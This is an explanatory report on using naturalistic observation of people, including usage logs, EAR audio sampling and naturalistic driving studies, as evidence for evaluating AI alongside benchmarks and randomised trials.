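# Naturalistic observation of human behaviour as evidence for evaluating AI

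## What naturalistic observation is and why it is proposed for evaluating AI

In naturalistic observation, a researcher records what people or animals do in their usual surroundings, without assigning them a task or altering the conditions. Biologists use it to learn what an animal eats in the wild, and psychologists use it to learn how pupils behave at school. EBSCO's reference entry *Naturalistic observation* says that the subjects ideally do not know anyone is watching, and that one difficulty with the method is that natural settings contain influences the researcher does not control.

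AI evaluation examines what an AI system can do and what happens when people use it. Most of it uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks let researchers compare systems quickly and cheaply, without involving users. Researchers can supplement them with naturalistic observation, which means recording people in the course of their own work and lives. This can show which tasks people bring to AI and how they use it. It can also show how well people do the same tasks unaided, which gives researchers a human standard to compare the AI with.

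### One activity studied six ways

Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a chatbot helps people plan their meals. She could study this in at least six ways.

| Method | What the researcher arranges | What she would have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic observation | Only the recording | The requests people typed with half a cabbage in the fridge, their follow-up questions, and the point where they stopped |
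| Field experiment | A change in the usual setting, such as a new button that turns a plan into a shopping list | What people did at home with the button, against what people did without it |
| Randomised trial | A draw that decides who gets the chatbot | The difference in, say, food spending between the two groups |
| Staged use | Recruited people, the real chatbot and a set task: five dinners for under £40 | The plans they produced and what they typed on the way |
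| Survey | Questions | What people remember, or care to report, about planning meals |
| Benchmark | A list of meal-planning prompts and a scoring rule | A score for the chatbot, with nobody's dinner involved |

The labels overlap a little, because a field study is any study carried out where the behaviour normally happens, which includes both naturalistic observation and field experiments. A randomised trial can run in people's kitchens or in a laboratory. Naturalistic observation differs from the others because the researcher chooses neither the task nor the conditions. Researchers can record behaviour with anything from a notebook to a camera. For chatbots, they mostly rely on usage records, meaning the conversations, actions and times that an AI product stores as people use it. Those records would include the meal plan but usually not whether anyone cooked it.

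Researchers use the word "naturalistic" more loosely than this. *CAIA in Practice* (2026) describes a four-week "naturalistic field evaluation" of an AI assistant for counsellors who advise people by text. The name largely fits, because the study used 36 authentic email threads with 321 messages, the software logged every interaction, and the counsellors could ignore the AI tools. But the researchers had first walked the counsellors through the system and told them to explore its AI tools and write down feedback, so it is impossible to tell from the logs how many would have opened the tools without that instruction. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in what it calls real-world trials, is even further from observation. Its trials count as staged use in this report, however lifelike the setting, because evaluators recruit participants, train them before testing and give them a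 code of conduct.

### Terms for what can go wrong

External validity is how far a result holds for people, tasks, settings and times other than those studied. Construct validity is how far a measure captures the quality it is named after. For example, a "meal-planning" score that only checks whether the calories add up measures arithmetic. Ecological validity, in common use, is how closely a study resembles the situation it is meant to inform. The term originally had a narrower meaning, discussed below.

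Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is observed. For example, someone who expects a nutritionist to read his chats may ask about fewer desserts. Psychologists who make sound recordings of daily life have tried to measure how large such changes are. The counterpart in AI models is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is being tested.

Selection bias occurs when the people or tasks recorded differ systematically from those the conclusion is about. Studies of software developers are a clear example. Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both the use of a system and the outcome. For example, people with free evenings may talk longer with a chatbot about dinner and also cook more, even if the chatbot has no effect on their cooking. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the AI system.

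A model grader is a language model that classifies or scores recorded conversations in place of a human coder. Researchers use one when they have more conversations than people could read. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) says a grader is valid only if its measurements agree with human intuition and reflect usefulness to real people, and that researchers should keep checking it against human judgements.

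### The argument for observing use

The case for observation can be put in four steps.

1. The tasks in benchmarks differ from the tasks people bring to AI systems.
2. The results people get depend on how they use a system, as well as on the system itself.
3. Therefore benchmark scores alone do not predict results in use.
4. Observation records both the tasks people bring and the way they use the system.

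So anyone who wants to predict results in use has reason to observe use, in addition to running benchmarks.

Benchmark tasks probably differ from the requests people make in everyday use. A benchmark author needs a self-contained question with a checkable answer, while a parent might type that the chicken has gone off and the children hate lentils. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, concludes that benchmark results often overestimate how useful systems are in practical settings. One reason is that models may have trained on the test questions. The report also points to newer benchmarks made from economically valuable tasks and remote jobs, so the gap varies considerably between benchmarks.

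However, a benchmark can be useful even if its tasks differ from those in the setting where the AI will be used. A vocabulary test can predict how well a child reads, although nobody reads word lists. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about ImageNet, an influential test of image recognition whose value never depended mainly on its particular categories. According to the paper, a benchmark needs to share enough of the structure of the eventual setting to predict performance there. Concluding that a benchmark fails to do this requires evidence beyond a difference in tasks.

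The claim that results depend on use has more support. In the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that the field mostly measures AI working alone against humans working alone, and so misses what the two achieve together. They cite an experiment by Chen and Chan on creative work with language models. Non-experts who used the model as a sounding board for their own drafts came closer to expert quality, whereas experts who let it write the draft did worse because they anchored on its text. A benchmark gives the model one score for both situations. Kulveit and colleagues also cite work by Bansal and others in which making an AI more accurate on its own could make the person and the AI perform worse as a team, because people found the more complex model harder to predict. The interface may matter too. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably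 Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that scores obtained through the programming interface developers use do not reliably carry over to the chat window everyone else uses.

*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compared models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, with their standing on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The model that did better on the puzzles was not necessarily the one people preferred. This suggests that benchmark scores can be poor predictors of how well a model serves people, but a vote for an answer doesn't show whether the answer helped someone complete a task. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tested whether benchmarks meant to measure the same concept rank models in the same order, using 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Agreement among safety benchmarks was often weak. Two safety benchmarks that rank models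 differently cannot both predict the same outcome well.

Neither result comes from comparing scores with what happens to users, and very little research makes that comparison. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of tests of common sense, uses the term criterion validity for whether the differences a benchmark finds between models match differences in a relevant outcome outside the benchmark. It describes the link between academic scores and later usefulness as relatively unmapped. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) likewise finds that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the outcomes they stand for, and adds that good performance with AI help can be mistaken for lasting ability. The evidence therefore supports a weaker third step than the one usually stated. For most benchmarks, nobody has shown whether the scores predict results in use.

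Kulveit and colleagues note that in real sessions users pick tasks that suit the AI, correct its output, solve some parts themselves and steer the rest over several turns. Records of use capture all of this mixed together, so a high success rate partly reflects users' good sense about what to ask. A researcher who took that rate as a measure of the AI would be wrong about the tasks people never tried.

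Kulveit and colleagues also recommend testing rather than observation. They propose three tiers: standalone benchmarks for screening, simulated users for quick design work, and real participants for systems close to deployment. To address the objection that recruiting people and getting ethical approval is far slower than running a dataset, they suggest sharing platforms and reserving real participants for the few systems that need them. They admit that simulated users probably lack the fatigue, moods and biases of real ones. Records of ordinary use already reflect these, but researchers who rely on them have no control over who does what.

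### The case for randomised trials

Giving up that control makes it harder to tell whether AI caused a result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers five principles and 33 guidelines for trials in which chance decides which participants get access to an AI system. Its central argument is that observing AI use and good results together does not show that the AI produced the results.

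The meal planners make the arithmetic plain. Suppose households that plan with a chatbot throw away 2 kilograms of food a month, and households that plan without one throw away 3. It is tempting to credit the chatbot with the missing kilogram. But the chatbot households may have been keener planners to begin with, and might have wasted only 2.4 kilograms without it. The gap then splits in two:

observed gap (1 kg) = effect of the chatbot on its users (0.4 kg) + difference that would have existed anyway (0.6 kg)

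The figure of 2.4 kilograms is the counterfactual, and no usage record contains it. A researcher can try to estimate it by comparing households of similar size, income and enthusiasm, but she can adjust only for traits she has measured. If she instead assigns the chatbot by coin flip, the two groups will have roughly equal numbers of keen planners and be roughly balanced on every other trait, measured or not. As the groups grow, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving an estimate of the effect of access to the chatbot.

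This is why the trial guidelines allow usage logs, deployment data and one-off surveys to support claims of association only. They give the example of early adopters, who tend to be more skilled or motivated than other people and so make an AI tool look better than it is. They also warn of effects from novelty or being watched, which wear off after a short study ends.

The guidelines describe several ways trials can fail. People in the group without AI may use it anyway. People in the group with AI may pass its output to colleagues or hardly use it, so the guidelines separate the effect of being offered a tool from the effect among those who used it. The provider may update the model during the trial. Even a trial without these problems may have tested a convenience sample of students for an hour on short, artificial tasks. The guidelines treat a single trial as evidence about one configuration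 of people, task and system, and recommend that researchers name the population, the comparison and the period in their claims.

Observation alone does not seem to answer the argument about causation, because more records of the same kind do not supply the missing counterfactual.

Quasi-experiments can provide some evidence of cause without a trial. In these studies, something other than the researcher divides people into groups, as when a product reaches one town a month before the next. The guidelines say such designs may be more practical in some organisations, but do not cover them or observational studies. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

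Before running a trial, researchers can use observation to decide which tasks and habits of use to include. A company learns little from a trial of five-dinner plans under £40 if most of its users want to rescue tonight's meal. The guidelines call a sound causal estimate "a credible answer to the wrong question" when the outcome was badly chosen.

### Brunswik and the sampling of situations

The psychologist Egon Brunswik raised the same difficulty about laboratory experiments in the 1940s. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage reconstruct his argument in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (2004). The standard experiment, which he called systematic design, varied one or a few factors and held the rest constant. Brunswik thought this distorted the behaviour being studied. In one classic task, observers judged the size of objects that were all at the same distance.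 Bigger objects then always cast bigger images on the eye, so the experimenter cannot tell whether people are judging the size of the object or of the image. More elaborate experiments combined every level of one factor with every level of another, equally often, which removed the correlations found in nature and could produce combinations that never occur there.

Brunswik's alternative was representative design. The researcher first defines the population of situations she wants to draw conclusions about, then samples situations from it, preferably at random, just as she would sample people. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, states the underlying rule that one may generalise only to the circumstances or objects one has sampled. Hammond, who had been Brunswik's student, also passed on his complaint that psychologists scrutinise how a study sampled its people but then generalise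 to situations nobody sampled.

Brunswik tried the method himself in 1944. For four weeks, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine, on the street, on campus, indoors and out. He stopped her at random intervals, in 180 situations altogether, and had her judge the size of whatever object was most conspicuous to her at that moment. He then made his own estimate and took the measurements. This was strictly a field study, since the experimenter interrupted the student and gave her a task, but the situations came from her own life. Hoffrage and Hertwig quote Brunswik's verdict that the sample might "not be perfectly representative of 'life'" but was more so than any laboratory design could be.

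The method was laborious, and Brunswik conceded that a full version would need large group projects and that his 180 situations lacked a precisely defined population. Usage records reduce the labour, because the product has already stored the situations, but researchers must still define the population. They could treat a random sample of meal-planning chats as representing one product's users last month, everyone who plans meals with AI, or everyone who plans meals, but the sample is random only for the first group.

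Brunswik used "ecological validity" in yet another sense, to mean the correlation between a cue and the fact in the world that it indicates. The term describes a cue in an environment and is unrelated to how lifelike an experiment looks. Dhami and colleagues give the example of a judge deciding on bail, who cannot see whether a defendant will abscond but can see how strong the defendant's ties to the community are. The ecological validity of community ties is how closely they correlate with absconding.

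Ecological validity in that older sense applies fairly well to benchmarks. A benchmark score is a cue that is supposed to indicate the results users get. Its ecological validity would be the correlation between scores and those results across many models, for a stated group of users and tasks. The correlation could be high for people planning meals but low for people planning a tax return.

### The trouble with "the real world"

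Later psychologists used Brunswik's phrase "ecological validity" without the correlation it originally referred to. In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) found that researchers applied the phrase to stimuli, tasks, settings, methods, results and even theories, and seldom defined it. They also object to "the real world" as a standard because it doesn't refer to any particular set of conditions. Nobody can therefore check whether a study represents it, and a critic can dismiss almost any experiment for falling short of it.

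Holleman and colleagues trace the dispute over artificial experiments to 1899. Edward Thorndike had timed how long hungry cats took to escape from boxes that opened when they pushed a latch. A critic named Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without saying specifically what was unfit about them. Holleman and colleagues side with Thorndike. They are just as doubtful about calling laboratory materials "simple" and daily life "complex". A blurred patch of stripes is simple to a vision scientist who can write down its equation, but odd to the volunteer looking at it.

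Holleman and colleagues' main example is a study of where people look while baking a cake together. The bakers seldom looked at each other, and the study's researchers remarked that they could not generalise about the amount of partner gaze in any given "real-world interaction". Holleman and colleagues argue that no such general category exists. They propose that researchers describe attention in specific situations, such as baking a cake, sitting in a waiting room or sharing a meal, identify what the task and social setting require in each, and then check which findings hold across situations.

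Much recent writing on AI evaluation is open to the same criticism. "Real-world" appears in the full titles of both *CIRCLE* and *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, but the term covers situations as different as a parent replanning dinner and a lawyer checking a contract, which share little except that they occur outside a laboratory. A researcher following Holleman and colleagues would name the features of meal planning that could change the result: how many people the meal is for, whether any of them has an allergy, whether the user can cook, whether they are on a phone in a shop or at a desk on Sunday, and which version of the chatbot they have. Researchers can then reproduce those features in a benchmark or trial, and readers can see which ones they left out.

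The entry on ecological validity in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is less critical of the vocabulary, on the grounds that the meanings of terms change as ideas develop and that this is no fault in itself. But it raises the same concern that researchers use the phrase as a formality in their own work or to attack other people's. It favours judging a study separately on its setting, the materials people respond to and the responses it measures, which in practice is close to what Holleman and colleagues ask for.

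Their remedy still leaves researchers to work out which features matter, since the list could go on indefinitely. Holleman and colleagues mention psychologists who would first watch people in everyday situations and then design the experiment. For the chatbot, that would mean reading what people ask about dinner and counting how often an allergy comes up before writing the benchmark.

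## Sound recordings of daily life in psychology

The psychologist Matthias Mehl and his colleagues have been recording the sounds of people's daily lives since 2001. Participants wear the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR), which automatically records short stretches of sound through the day. Researchers using it have measured how much recording disturbs people and how well coders agree on what they hear, both of which anyone who observes people using AI also needs to know.

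### How the recorder works

*The Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)* (Mehl, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2001) described a tape recorder that ran for 30 seconds every 12 minutes over two to four days. Researchers now use a phone app, but the procedure has hardly changed. *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)* (Manson and Robbins, 2017) describes the procedure, in which participants clip the device to their clothes and wear it while they are awake. It stays off overnight. Participants know roughly how often it records, but a passcode keeps them from finding out when. They also note, hour by hour, what they were doing and whether they had the device on. When they return it, they can listen to their clips in private and delete any of them before a researcher hears them.

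For each remaining clip, coders then type out what the wearer said and tick categories from a list, such as at home, in a car, eating, watching television, alone, with a friend, laughing or crying. This produces a table with one row per clip, which researchers can use to compute, for example, the share of clips in which someone is talking.

*Are women really (not) more talkative than men?* (Tidwell, Danvers and colleagues, 2025) credits Brunswik with the idea of sampling situations this way. His own 1944 study used interruptions and set tasks, which the EAR avoids.

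### How many words people speak in a day

The best-known EAR study found little difference between how much women and men talk. In 2007, Mehl and colleagues used recordings of 396 students, most of them in Austin, Texas, to test a claim from the psychiatrist Louann Brizendine's book *The Female Brain*. She wrote that a woman uses about 20,000 words a day and a man about 7,000, but the claim had no data behind it. In the recordings, women averaged 16,215 words a day and men 15,669. The difference of 546 words was tiny compared with the variation within each sex, where the standard deviation was more than 7,000.

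Nobody recorded these students for a whole day. Tidwell and colleagues explain the extrapolation with a participant who spoke 3,200 words in 400 clips of 30 seconds:

3,200 words ÷ 400 clips = 8 words per clip

8 words × 120 half-minutes = 960 words per hour

960 words × 17 waking hours = 16,320 words per day

The 400 clips add up to 3 hours and 20 minutes of sound, from which the researchers extrapolate the daily total. With clips of this length, one extra word per clip adds 2,040 words to that total, so a gap of 546 words a day comes to about a quarter of a word per clip. The researchers assume that every adult is awake for 17 hours a day, because sleep guidelines recommend at least seven hours of sleep. If this participant was awake for only 16 hours, her total falls by 960 words.

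For the replication, Tidwell and colleagues pooled 22 samples that the 2007 study had not used. The samples contained 631,030 recordings of 2,197 people aged 10 to 94 in the United States, Switzerland, Serbia and Australia. Before computing anyone's daily word count, they registered their analysis plan, including a rule that a difference below 1,000 words a day would count as too small to matter in practice.

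Men averaged 11,950 words and women 13,349. Some samples were more talkative than others, and the share of women varied between samples, so the researchers estimated the difference between men and women within the same sample, which was 1,073 words. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, ran from 316 to 1,824. Because the interval includes values below and above 1,000, the result was inconclusive under their rule, although they could rule out that men talk more overall.

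The only clear difference was among people aged 25 to 64, where women spoke an estimated 3,275 more words than men (interval 1,492 to 5,074). Tidwell and colleagues suggest that women may talk more to children and others in their care, but they could not test this with their design. In the other three age groups the interval included zero, and among older adults the estimate was higher for men.

So a sample five times the size of the original left the main question open, partly because people vary so much. Individual estimates ranged from 62 to 124,134 words a day. The man with the highest estimate would have had to speak about 122 words a minute for 17 hours without a pause, so that figure is probably an extrapolation error.

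Legal and ethical limits often keep people from wearing the EAR at work, so the clips contain too much family and leisure talk, and the calculation then extrapolates from that talk to working hours. Recruiting more participants would not fix this. Tidwell and colleagues cite evidence that men talk more than women in some workplace settings, so the missing hours could change the comparison between men and women.

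The average was also about 3,000 words lower than in 2007. In an unplanned analysis, Tidwell and colleagues estimated that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year, with an interval of 25 to 652. According to the University of Arizona's *Do women talk more than men?*, the researchers suspect that digital communication is replacing speech. A sound recorder does not capture typed conversation, much as a chatbot's logs do not capture what its user says to a colleague.

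### Whether people behave differently when they wear it

In *An empirical analysis of the obtrusiveness of and participants' compliance*, Mehl and Holleran (2007) followed 96 people who wore the EAR for two days and 11 who wore it for 10 or 11 days. Participants found the device relatively obtrusive for about two hours and then got used to it.

Manson and Robbins gave the same questionnaire to 72 students in California. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a great deal), the students rated their general awareness of the device at 3.0, the change in their behaviour at 1.4, and the device's influence on how they talked at 1.3. In the recordings, which provide a check on these self-reports, the students mentioned the study in 1.9% of their conversations.

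These numbers are only partly reassuring. The questionnaire relies on people judging a change in themselves that they may not have noticed. Counting mentions of the study identifies people who talk about the microphone, but misses those who hold back gossip because of it. A proper test would compare the recordings with the same people's behaviour when they are not being recorded, but that behaviour is hard to measure without a recording.

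Participants can also shape the record by deleting clips or not wearing the device. The students in Manson and Robbins's study deleted 1.1% of their clips on average. Most deleted none, and one deleted 17.6%. The loss is small but probably not random, since people presumably delete what embarrasses them. Coders judged from the sound that students were not wearing the device 8.1% of the time. The students' own estimate was 13.9%, and the two measures correlated at only 0.29.

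Selection bias may be a bigger problem than reactivity. Manson and Robbins compared their volunteers with 162 students at the same university who had only filled in a questionnaire for a course. The volunteers scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.31 lower on emotionality, a trait that includes anxiety. A study of how carefully people check an AI's answers could give misleading results if conscientious people are more likely to take part.

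### What people report and what the recordings contain

People can sometimes describe their own behaviour accurately, but researchers cannot always rely on asking them. *Assessing language background and experiences among heritage bilinguals* cites a study in which participants judged quite well how much they listened to music, watched television or talked to others. It also cites a comparison in which Americans rated themselves as more talkative than Mexicans did, but the recordings did not confirm this difference.

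Tidwell and colleagues had self-ratings of talkativeness from 1,227 participants. Among those aged 18 to 24, women rated themselves 0.38 standard deviations above men, but the difference in recorded words was 0.11. Among those aged 25 to 64, the recorded difference (0.32) was larger than the self-rated difference (0.23). Among older adults, women rated themselves slightly more talkative, but recorded word counts were slightly higher for men. Because the direction of the error varies with age, a researcher with only self-reports could not correct them by a fixed amount.

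Self-reports seem especially weak for qualities people would like to have. *Ways of Knowing Compassion* describes an EAR study in which people's ratings of their own mindfulness were unrelated to the helpful and considerate behaviour that coders heard. *Dispositional mindfulness in daily life* gives three reasons to distrust self-reports here: people can report only what they notice, they tend to give flattering answers, and mindful people may report their behaviour more accurately than others, which would make the measurement error depend on the trait being studied. A survey that asks people how critically they read a chatbot's answers would probably have the same problems.

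Recordings, by contrast, capture only what a bystander could hear, so a researcher who wants to know what someone felt or intended still has to ask them.

### Time sampling and event sampling

The EAR uses time sampling, meaning it records on a schedule regardless of what is happening. For *Social Reminiscence in Older Adults' Everyday Conversations*, researchers set phones to record 72 clips a day at random times for four days. This produced 288 clips and 144 minutes of sound per person, or 2.5% of the four days. Because the schedule doesn't depend on what the person is doing, the share of clips containing an activity estimates the share of time the person spends on it.

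The drawback is that the recordings often miss short, rare events. If a couple argues for five minutes once a day, a 30-second clip every 12.5 minutes will overlap the argument on about 44% of days (5.5 ÷ 12.5). Even then, the coders hear at most 30 seconds of the argument and may never learn what started it.

In event sampling, the researcher defines an event, such as an argument, and then records each one from beginning to end. This requires someone to notice when an event begins. If participants start the recorder themselves, they also decide which arguments count. *Cross-species conversations*, a 2026 paper on how people talk to their pets, favours the EAR partly because people who activate their own recordings are more likely to censor themselves or perform for the recorder.

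Researchers can also record the whole day and pick out passages later, as many who study child language do. In *Longform recordings of everyday life*, Cychosz, Romeo and colleagues (2020) note that short clips reduce the risk of capturing something private but may be useless for studying how an interaction unfolds. The same trade-off applies to chatbot conversations. A random sample of single messages would show what people ask about, but not how they respond when the answer is wrong.

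### Agreement between coders

If two coders hear the same clip differently, the results depend on who coded it. The percentage of clips on which coders agree is a poor measure of consistency when a behaviour is rare. For example, if two coders judge whether the person wearing the recorder is laughing in the same 100 clips, and laughter is rare, they will agree on most clips because both will mark it absent.

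| | Coder B: laughing | Coder B: not laughing |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: laughing** | 15 | 5 |
| **Coder A: not laughing** | 5 | 75 |

They agree on 90 clips. But each coder ticked "laughing" for 20 clips, and two people who ticked 20% of the boxes at random would often agree as well. They would both tick "laughing" for 4% of clips (0.2 × 0.2) and both leave it blank for 64% (0.8 × 0.8), which makes 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders filled:

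kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If two coders agreed on whether laughter was present in 90 of 100 clips, kappa would be 0.80 if each had heard it in half the clips, but 0.11 if each had heard it in only six, with one clip in common.

Manson and Robbins had 11 research assistants code the same 110 test clips. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.72 on whether the participant was wearing the device and 0.82 on whether a conversation mentioned the study. Each participant's clips then went to a single coder. Coders can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all mistake a voice on the television for the wearer's. The same is true of a model grader and a human coder, whose agreement researchers can also measure with kappa.

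### The hours of work

Coding usually takes five or six times as long as the audio. Tidwell and colleagues had an average of 164 minutes of usable sound per participant, so at that rate coding would take about 14 to 16 hours per person and 30,000 to 36,000 hours for all 2,197. They report that hundreds of research assistants worked for tens of thousands of hours, which is consistent with this estimate.

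Training coders also takes time. For *Empathy is associated with older adults' social behaviors and verbal emotional expressions*, a study with 117,145 transcribed files, four students first coded transcripts from five participants and settled their disagreements in weekly meetings. They then practised on transcripts from 16 more participants, and two more coders joined and were trained. Software can do some of the coding. The reminiscence study used machine learning to detect when older adults were reminiscing, but research assistants had first typed out every clip and translated the Swiss German into standard German.

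### People who never agreed to be recorded

The person wearing the recorder signs a consent form, but the friends, children and shop assistants she talks to do not. Between 11 and 13 US states, depending on the legal opinion, require the consent of everyone in a recorded conversation, including California. Manson and Robbins therefore gave each participant a large button to wear, with a picture of a microphone and the words "This conversation may be recorded". On their lawyers' advice, they treated anyone who kept talking as having consented.

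Only six of the 72 students mentioned bad reactions to the button, such as disapproving friends or staring strangers. The students rated the EAR as slightly less obtrusive than Mehl and Holleran's participants had without a button, possibly because people had become used to smartphones in the ten years between the studies. But the researchers could not question the bystanders, and they concede that strangers may have avoided anyone wearing such a button. The button, which was meant to protect bystanders, could therefore have changed the behaviour under study.

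Many people are uneasy about sound recordings. Cychosz and colleagues cite a survey of 210 American parents in which 41% were at least somewhat willing to share audio of their children's daily lives. They recommend that participants be free to pause the recorder or mark passages for deletion. They also describe software that keeps only features of the sound, such as word counts.

Discarding the audio protects everyone recorded, but then nobody can check the counts against it. Tidwell and colleagues published their word counts and code but withheld the recordings and transcripts for privacy. Outsiders can rerun the statistics but cannot check whether a coder heard a clip correctly.

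### Whether laboratory findings fail outside the laboratory

Researchers often justify this labour by saying that behaviour in a laboratory is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Other psychologists have tested that claim by comparing the average laboratory effect with the average field effect on the same question. In 1999 Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman collected 38 such pairs from 21 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. They found that laboratory and field effects correlated at 0.73, and concluded that laboratory studies had produced truths rather than trivialities.

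*Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) repeated the comparison with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses. With one outlier removed, the overall correlation was almost the same, at 0.71, but correlations varied widely between subfields.

| Subfield | Pairs of effects | Correlation between laboratory and field |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial–organisational (behaviour at work) | 72 | 0.89 |
| Personality | 22 | 0.83 |
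| Education | 7 | 0.71 |
| Consumer | 7 | 0.59 |
| Social | 80 | 0.53 |
| Developmental | 3 | −0.82 |

*Do psychology findings replicate outside the lab?* (Jarrett, 2012) points out that three pairs are far too few to conclude anything about developmental psychology. The contrast between the two largest groups is more reliable. The overall correlation drops to 0.55 without the studies of behaviour at work.

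In 30 of 215 pairs (14%), the field and laboratory effects ran in opposite directions. In the 1999 collection, for example, women were slightly more helpful than men in laboratory studies, but men were more helpful in field studies. Effects reversed in 21 of 80 cases in social psychology and 2 of 71 in research on work. Mitchell attributes part of this difference to social psychologists studying more small effects. Small laboratory effects reversed in 22.7% of cases and large ones in 2.6%.

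Laboratory and field effects can also be highly correlated but differ in size. If every effect were half as big in the field as in the laboratory, the correlation would still be 1. In Mitchell's data, the average effect was a correlation of 0.17 in both settings, but the differences between paired laboratory and field effects had a standard deviation of 0.18. So a laboratory study usually gets the direction of an effect right, but if the effect is small, the study is a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

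The pairs are not a random sample of psychology, because meta-analyses require topics with plenty of research. Mitchell's "field" studies also include some that were only more realistic than lab studies, such as those using real groups instead of groups the experimenter had assembled. Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, found a correlation of 0.73 for experiments that social scientists had run in parallel in both settings. They caution that the ad hoc way researchers construct such comparisons may distort the figure.

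At least for large effects, then, the direction found in the laboratory tends to hold outside it. If AI benchmarks resemble psychology experiments in this respect, how well their results carry over to real use will depend on the kind of task, and a large difference between two models will be more likely to hold than a small one.

The case for the EAR holds even if laboratory findings are correct. The meta-analyses compare effects, such as whether anonymity makes people more aggressive, rather than how often things happen in ordinary life. An experimenter who decides when people talk, and for how long, cannot find out how many words they speak in an ordinary day.

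## Recorded human driving as a standard for automated driving

Comparing the safety of automated cars and human drivers requires knowing how often people crash, which cannot be measured in a laboratory. Police reports cover only the crashes that the police hear about. Researchers have filled some of the gap with naturalistic driving studies, in which cameras and sensors record volunteers driving their own cars as usual for months.

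### Two studies of ordinary driving

Dingus, Klauer and colleagues (2006) describe the first large study of this kind in *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Phase II*. They fitted 100 cars in and around Washington, DC, with radar, motion sensors and five video channels, and recorded each car for 12 to 13 months. Nobody gave the drivers instructions or rode with them. The radar sat behind plastic number plates, and the camera facing the driver sat behind smoked plastic. Drivers seemed to get used to the equipment within an hour.

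The owners of 78 cars received $125 a month, plus a bonus at the end. The researchers lent the other 22 cars to drivers under 30. A few people switched from their own car to a lent one during the study, and they had more crashes and other incidents per mile in the lent car, perhaps because they would not have to pay for repairs. The study may therefore have changed how these people drove as well as recording it.

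The second US Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) used the same method on a much larger scale between 2010 and 2013, at six sites including Seattle, Tampa and Buffalo. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) reports the events found in the data, and TRB's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* gives the distance driven.

| | 100-Car | SHRP 2 |
|---|---|---|
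| Drivers | 241 | about 3,400 |
| Distance | about 2 million miles | about 35 million miles |
| All crashes | 82 | 1,549 |
| Crashes at police-report level | 15 (reported) | 271 (probably reportable) |
| Near-crashes | 761 | 2,705 |
| All crashes per million miles | 41 | 44 |
| Police-level crashes per million miles | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Near-crashes per million miles | 381 | 77 |

The payments to volunteers were small compared with the labour involved. SHRP 2 staff looked at almost 6.5 million trip files just to check who was driving, and discarded more than a tenth of them because the driver had probably not consented.

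### Finding a crash in a million hours of video

SHRP 2 produced more than a million hours of video, too much for anyone to watch, so researchers use triggers, which are patterns in the sensor data that often accompany a crash or a narrow escape. In the 100-Car study, one trigger was braking at 0.76 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. When a car crossed a threshold like this, software copied the video from 60 seconds before the trigger to 30 seconds after it. A trained reviewer watched the clip and decided whether anything dangerous had happened. Reviewers could sort about 50 clips an hour.

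For SHRP 2, Hankey and colleagues used a dozen triggers to flag possible crashes and conflicts, including hard braking, sharp swerves and the activation of anti-lock brakes. Braking at 0.65 g or more worked best, but only 22% of the moments it flagged contained a crash, a near-crash or a milder conflict. For the swerve trigger, the figure was less than 1%. The braking trigger found 9,256 of these events, so reviewers must have checked about 42,000 clips, which would take more than 800 hours at 50 clips an hour.

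Dingus and colleagues tried to define a near-crash from sensor data alone, without the reviewers. They failed, mainly because drivers often brake just as hard, at similar distances from the car ahead, when there is no danger.

Reviewers also described each SHRP 2 crash and near-crash using 75 variables, such as the weather and what the driver was doing. In tests, their answers matched an expert's 88% of the time, a raw percentage that isn't corrected for chance agreement as a kappa would be. Agreement was lowest on traffic density, at 63%.

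Triggers miss some events. If another car nearly hits a volunteer's car from the side and the volunteer neither brakes nor swerves, the sensors may register nothing unusual. Hankey and colleagues expected later researchers to find more events, especially near-crashes. The abstract of *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods* gives higher totals of more than 1,900 crashes and 6,900 near-crashes.

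### What police reports leave out

Only 15 of the 82 crashes in the 100-Car study were reported to the police. Dingus and colleagues conclude that people in cities and suburbs may crash over five times as often as police record. Their count includes any contact that measurably transferred energy, even a tyre hitting a kerb. Of the 69 crashes with complete data, 36 were light contacts or tyre strikes, 21 caused damage but went unreported, and 12 were in police records. Without the light contacts and tyre strikes, there were a little under three crashes for every one reported.

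The video also showed what drivers were doing just before a crash, which they may not remember or may prefer to hide. The driver was inattentive in 78% of crashes and 65% of near-crashes, whereas earlier estimates for distraction had been around 25%. Part of the increase comes from a wider definition, since Dingus and colleagues included drowsiness, brief glances at nothing in particular, and badly timed checks of mirrors or blind spots. Drowsiness alone contributed to 12% of crashes, compared with 2 to 4% in most crash databases.

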